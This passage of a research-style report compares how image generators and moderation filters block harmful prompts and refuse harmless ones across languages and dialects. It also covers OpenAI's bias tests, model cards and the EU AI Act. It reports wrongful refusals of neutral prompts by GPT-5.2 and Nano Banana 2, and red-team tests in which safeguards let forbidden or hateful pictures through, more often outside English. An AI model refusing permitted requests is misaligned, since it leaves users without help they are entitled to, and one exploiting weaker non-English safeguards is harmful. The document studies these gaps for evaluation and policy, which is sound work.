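The other seven generators had almost no protection in English, since each drew at least 96% of the requested pictures. Their small differences between the languages, at most 2.2 percentage points, are therefore not evidence that protection transfers.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested OpenAI's moderation tool on image prompts, using machine translations of the English originals.

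| Language of the prompt | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard American English | 30.0% | 0.2% |
| Standard German | 31.9% | 0.4% |
| Bavarian | 24.1% | 0.3% |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 27.7% | 0.2% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 25.2% | 0.3% |

The tool did about as well in standard German as in English, and a little worse in standard Arabic. Its performance dropped more from German to Bavarian than from English to Arabic. It flagged about 25% for Jamaican English, so protection also varies within English. Language models wrote the dialect versions, which may not match how people write.

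The gap is wider for languages with less data. In *SEALGuard* (2025), OpenAI's tool caught 59.7% of unsafe text prompts in English but only 29.4% in nine Southeast Asian languages. LlamaGuard 8B, an open filter, caught 58.8% in English and 49.6% in the other nine.

*Not Safe for All* also compared two safeguards inside Stable Diffusion 1.4. PromptGuard adds a learned safety text to the prompt's embedding, while Safe Latent Diffusion steers the noise removal, much as *Fair Diffusion* does. With harmless prompts, PromptGuard moved the picture far from the request in 20% of cases in standard English and 50% in Chicano English, while Safe Latent Diffusion did so in at most 1% of cases in both. This supports the idea that correcting the picture depends less on the user's wording than correcting the text does. The support is only partial, because all the prompts were in varieties of English and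 Safe Latent Diffusion did behave differently with harmful prompts in Jamaican English.

A model can also look safe because it doesn't understand the request. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) translated a set of unsafe prompts into Chinese and switched off all external filters. Two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 had produced unsafe pictures 28% and 20% of the time in English, but in Chinese they produced only damaged or unrelated pictures. Generators built on language models did produce unsafe pictures in Chinese, and VILA-U had the highest average rate, at 24%. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) calls the same pattern in models that answer in text "safety-by-failure". One model it tested gave unsafe answers to at least 24% of harmful requests in the languages it knew best,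 but only 4% in Urdu.

A model can comprehend better without becoming less safe. In *MSTS* (2025), GPT-4o gave no unsafe answers to risky questions with pictures, in English or in ten other languages. For MiniCPM-2.6, a smaller model, 3.0% of answers were unsafe in English and 7.5% in the other languages.

### Harmless requests that systems refuse

Wrongful refusals, by contrast, are sometimes more common in English. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Most of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity, and GPT-5.2 refused 17.8% of the prompts about a "Black person". Gemini refused none of the neutral prompts in either language.

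In *TukaBench* (2026), models often refused nearly half of the harmless prompts, with no clear gap between English and six African languages. But in the African languages they gave more answers that missed the point, which help the user no more than a refusal would. An older test of text filters, *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (2024), did find more false alarms in low-resource languages.

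There is much less evidence for image generators. DALL-E 3's refusals varied widely in the audit by Urman and colleagues, but language and place changed together, so the variation may not be due to language. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) found large differences between products. Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests and 44.0% of those about race, including some neutral ones, while GPT Image 2 failed on 0.3%. Neither that study nor *OVERT* (2025) compares languages, but *OVERT* found that generators that blocked more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. If that trade-off also holds between languages, people who prompt GPT Image 2 in Chinese may get fewer wrongful refusals along with their weaker protection.

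Developers have started to train filters in more languages. *PolyGuard* (2025) covers 17, and *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) offers more than a million safety prompts in 44. But *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that much of the data for such filters is machine-translated from English. Translating each request into English before filtering it can also work well, although Dan and colleagues warn that translation can lose or add offensive meaning, especially with dialects and heavily inflected languages.

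### What would have to be true for images

The text results will hold in pictures only if the language model's fairness training affects what the image model draws. This is most likely when the language model revises the prompt. If the training leads it to write "a female doctor" half of the time for "Doktor", and the image model follows the text, the pictures will change. The training has less influence when the language model only encodes the prompt. The image model has learned from captioned pictures what a doctor looks like, and it can keep drawing men even if the language model would no longer write "he".

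The training also has to teach a proportion. With toxicity, the harmless answer is always better than the insult. With "a doctor", neither a man nor a woman is wrong in a single picture. Suppose a developer makes pairs of revised prompts that differ only in the doctor's gender, and marks the woman as the better answer in a share *q* of them. At the minimum of the DPO loss:

new odds of a woman = old odds × (*q* / (1 − *q*))^(1/β)

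If *q* is one half, the odds stay the same, so a balanced data set leaves the old skew in place. With β at 0.1, a model that starts with 20% women reaches an even split when *q* is about 0.535. If *q* were 0.6, it would overshoot to about 94% women. Real training stops short of the exact minimum, but the method is clearly sensitive to *q*.

This matters for transfer because the correction multiplies the odds. Raising the share of women from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds by four. If the share for German prompts starts at 10%, the same correction raises it to about 31%. As with the edits to a single concept, the German pictures would still show mostly men even if the correction transferred in full.

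Later training could also weaken the correction, just as it can weaken a model's refusals. Dan and colleagues describe a study in which teaching a model a new low-resource language had this effect on refusals, even with no harmful data. Debiasing a generator in English and then teaching it Hindi otherwise looks promising, but a developer who did so would have to remeasure the bias in English as well as measure it in Hindi.

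## What developers test and what rules require

A developer who debiases an image generator in English and then trains it on Hindi needs a bias score for each language. Companies may keep such scores internally, but outsiders see only what they publish, mostly in system cards and model cards, which describe a model and how the company tested it.

### OpenAI's bias test

In March 2025, OpenAI published a bias test that compared GPT-4o's new image generation with DALL-E 3. Some prompts, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", described one person without stating gender or race. Others asked for groups, such as three construction workers. OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times.

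| Result | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men, single-person prompts | 86% | 79% |
| Men, group prompts | 61% | 56% |
| Single-person prompts that produced both genders | 35% | 46% |
| Gender entropy, single-person prompts | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| White people, single-person prompts | 90% | 67% |
| Black people, single-person prompts | 0% | 19% |

Counting the prompts that produced both genders is a weak test. If each picture has a 5% chance of showing a woman, a set of 20 has about a 64% chance of including at least one. At 30%, the set will almost always include one. A generator that shows women 5% of the time in German and 30% in English would therefore look much more consistent across the two languages on this measure than it is.

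Entropy is more informative. For a prompt with a share *w* of women, it is:

entropy = −*w* log₂ *w* − (1 − *w*) log₂(1 − *w*)

The entropy is 1 when men and women appear equally often and 0 when only one gender appears. GPT-4o drew 21% women overall, which would give an entropy of 0.74 if every prompt had the same mix. OpenAI reports 0.27, so the women must be concentrated in a minority of the prompts. If OpenAI averaged the entropy over prompts, as seems likely, the figures imply a mean absolute deviation (MAD) of about 0.4, where the worst possible score is 0.5. GPT-4o did better than DALL-E 3 but was still very skewed.

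OpenAI doesn't state which languages the bias prompts were in. The examples are in English, but the full set may have included others. If it did, OpenAI pooled the results across languages, so they can't show whether bias was worse in German.

OpenAI also doesn't set a target. It denies that there is one correct balance, and says its eventual goal is pictures "more localized to any one user's particular location". Under that goal, the same prompt might be meant to produce different people in Delhi and London. OpenAI would need a target for each place before anyone could call a gap between Hindi and English results a failure.

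To improve the results, OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training. That could help in many languages, because it changes the model itself. But the company gave no details of the examples or the languages of their captions.

A separate test checked for overcorrection, the problem that led Google to pause Gemini's pictures of people. It used prompts such as "The founding fathers", which describe people whose demographics are historically fixed. GPT-4o's pictures matched the expected demographics 97% of the time, and DALL-E 3's matched 92% of the time. A model could pass this test in English and still show the wrong demographics for a German prompt such as "Trümmerfrauen", the women who cleared rubble from German cities after the Second World War.

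### A disagreement about DALL-E 3

OpenAI's figures for DALL-E 3 are hard to reconcile with those of Klassert and colleagues, who found about as many women as men in the model's pictures. For English prompts, they found that 43% of faces were white and 16% were Black. OpenAI found that 90% of people were white and none were Black with single-person prompts, while 81% were white and 3% were Black with group prompts. The pictures in the study by Böckling and colleagues were mostly of young white people, which is closer to OpenAI's findings.

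Different prompts and classifiers could explain some of this, but probably not all of it. How people access the model may matter too. In OpenAI's test, a chat model decided whether to call DALL-E 3 and presumably wrote the prompt. For developers who use the programming interface, a different step with different instructions may rewrite the prompt. Urman and colleagues did see DALL-E 3 turn "a family" into a racially mixed one through that interface.

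If the correction depended on whether images were requested through the programming interface or ChatGPT, a good result in the interface would be weak evidence about ChatGPT, even in English. Researchers comparing two languages should therefore use the same route for both and report which one they used.

### What the newer cards cover

OpenAI's cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April 2026, and ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, include no demographic bias test, so outsiders can't tell from them whether OpenAI made the improvement it planned in 2025.

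Both cards report tests of whether users can get pictures that break OpenAI's rules, for example on violence or sexual content. OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures on Images 2.0, and 99.1% ended safely. In the later test, 1.64% of prompts got a forbidden picture past the safeguards of Images 2.0 and 1.09% got one past those of its successor's Sunburst version, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither card states the languages of the prompts.

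A failure rate pooled across languages could hide a large gap between them. Suppose 90% of the test prompts were in English, and the safeguards failed on 0.5% of those but on 5% of the prompts in other languages. The overall failure rate would be 0.95%, which looks acceptable even though the safeguards failed ten times as often outside English.

In OpenAI's own test of Images 2.0, the failure rate for hateful content was 0.36%. In *AnimalFarm*, the same generation of model drew hateful cartoons for more than half of the English prompts and about three quarters of the Chinese ones. The tests used different prompts, different definitions of hate and possibly different safeguards, so the results don't contradict each other. But only *AnimalFarm* reports results separately by language, which revealed the gap between English and Chinese.

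Some of OpenAI's categories are also too small to split by language. The percentages for extremism are consistent with a set of just 39 prompts, which would leave about four per language if split across ten languages.

OpenAI has since released Images 2.6. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, so a language used for only one image in a thousand would still account for 4 million. The company's *Deployment safety* page says the new system card covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. This summary doesn't mention a bias test, but it is so short that it might have left one out.

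Google also publishes model cards for its image generators. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* compares Nano Banana 2, which has since had a successor, with rival models on overall preference, visual quality and the accuracy of infographics. On overall preference, Nano Banana 2 scored 1073 without search tools, and GPT-Image-1.5 scored 1047. These scores can help someone choose a product, but they don't measure social bias, so a generator that drew every doctor as a man could still rank first on all of them.

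The model card for FLUX.1-dev, a German open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), warns that the model may amplify social biases but gives no measurements. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen-Image, a Chinese open-weight model, gives separate English and Chinese scores for abilities such as writing long texts inside a picture. Developers could also report, for each language, how their models depict people.

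### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers can fill some of these gaps, but companies control what they see. Urman and colleagues explain that users typically can't turn off prompt revision, and that the revised prompts are visible through programming interfaces but not on the ordinary websites. Someone who asks ChatGPT in Turkish for a picture of a doctor can therefore see that the doctor is a man, but can't check whether the revised prompt included the word "he".

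Even the programming interfaces are an unreliable source of revised prompts, since a company can stop returning them, as xAI did. An audit that needs these prompts can cover only companies that provide them, so a company with an embarrassing rewriting step has a reason to withhold them.

Audits also go out of date quickly. The team collected its GPT-Image-1.5 data in April 2026, the same month OpenAI released Images 2.0. OpenAI had released two more versions by early November.

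Testing one language costs much less than running a full multilingual benchmark. Friedrich and colleagues estimated that running MAGBIG on DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3 would cost $30,000 or more, enough for 726,000 pictures at about four cents each. A test of 150 occupations in one language, again with 100 pictures per occupation, would cost about $600 per model. A university group could afford that for several languages.

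Outsiders cannot buy access to the uncorrected version of a commercial model, though, so only the company can show how much the correction changed the model's results in each language.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to test image generators for bias in several languages, but the text adopted in 2024 doesn't clearly require it. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, general-purpose models can include text-to-image models if the developer used enough computing power to train them. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, including "methods to detect identifiable biases, where applicable".

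That phrase appears in a passage about the data used for training, testing and validation. It doesn't limit skew in the finished pictures or mention languages, so a developer that had looked for bias only in English captions could argue that it had complied. The documentation goes to regulators on request, not to the public, so it wouldn't help an outside auditor.

Article 55 adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", mainly those trained with the most computing power. Developers must evaluate these models and carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful or unintended outputs. The article doesn't specify which languages to test, either. It could still apply to image generation built into a very large model such as the one behind ChatGPT, although it mainly addresses large-scale harm.

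The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, is voluntary. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories with the largest models must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A skew toward male doctors is not on this list, and although signatories may also have to consider risks to fundamental rights, they have much more discretion over those.

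OpenAI's plans to make its pictures more diverse are voluntary too. In its 2025 bias test, the company did not commit to a particular score, a deadline or a list of languages.

Governments have also run some multilingual tests, but on text. In 2025 a network of national AI safety institutes published a joint test of two language models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. Singapore's media regulator earlier organized a challenge in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural stereotypes in four language models, in English and in their own languages. Similar tests of image generators would be a natural next step, and easier in one way, because testers in different countries can look at the same picture without translating it.

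A useful rule would also have to define what counts as passing. Smith and colleagues call this "threshold fairness", as opposed to "target fairness", which only sets an ideal and measures the distance to it. One study they cite set a limit of five percentage points and found that only 8 of 43 occupations came that close to the actual US workforce. Without such a limit, a regulator who learned that a generator had a MAD of 0.10 in English and 0.30 in German would have no basis for saying that the German version had failed.

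### Every language or a sample?

The best argument for testing every language is that failures are hard to predict. No one could have predicted from grammar that MultiFusion would be more skewed in Spanish than in French, and OpenAI's moderation tool did worse in Bavarian than in standard German. A developer who tested only French and standard German would have missed both problems.

Random sampling can easily miss a problem as well. If *k* of *N* languages have a serious failure and the developer tests *n* of them, the chance of missing every failure is:

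chance of a miss = C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If three of 50 languages fail and developers test a random sample of ten, the chance of missing all three is about 50%. If only one language fails, the chance of missing it is 80%.

The main argument for testing only a sample of languages is the amount of human work involved. Native speakers have to check the translations, and someone has to decide what counts as a neutral prompt in each language. Friedrich and colleagues needed several sets of prompts for German alone. Few companies could do this well for 50 languages before every release, especially if they release a version every couple of months. Testing a carefully chosen sample with good prompts may reveal more than testing every language carelessly.

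Generating the pictures is cheap by comparison. A test with 20 pictures for each of 150 occupations needs 3,000 pictures per language, which cost $120 at four cents each. That is enough to estimate the overall share of women to within about two percentage points. Chance alone would produce a MAD of about 0.09, but the effect would be the same in every language, so large differences between languages would still be visible. Fifty languages would take 150,000 pictures, which people using OpenAI's products generate in less than half a minute.

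A developer could reasonably run a cheap automatic test in every language it supports. The test would also need to check that the pictures show the right occupation. Native speakers could then examine only the languages with poor results and a random few that seemed fine, because a bad machine translation can hide a skew as well as create one.
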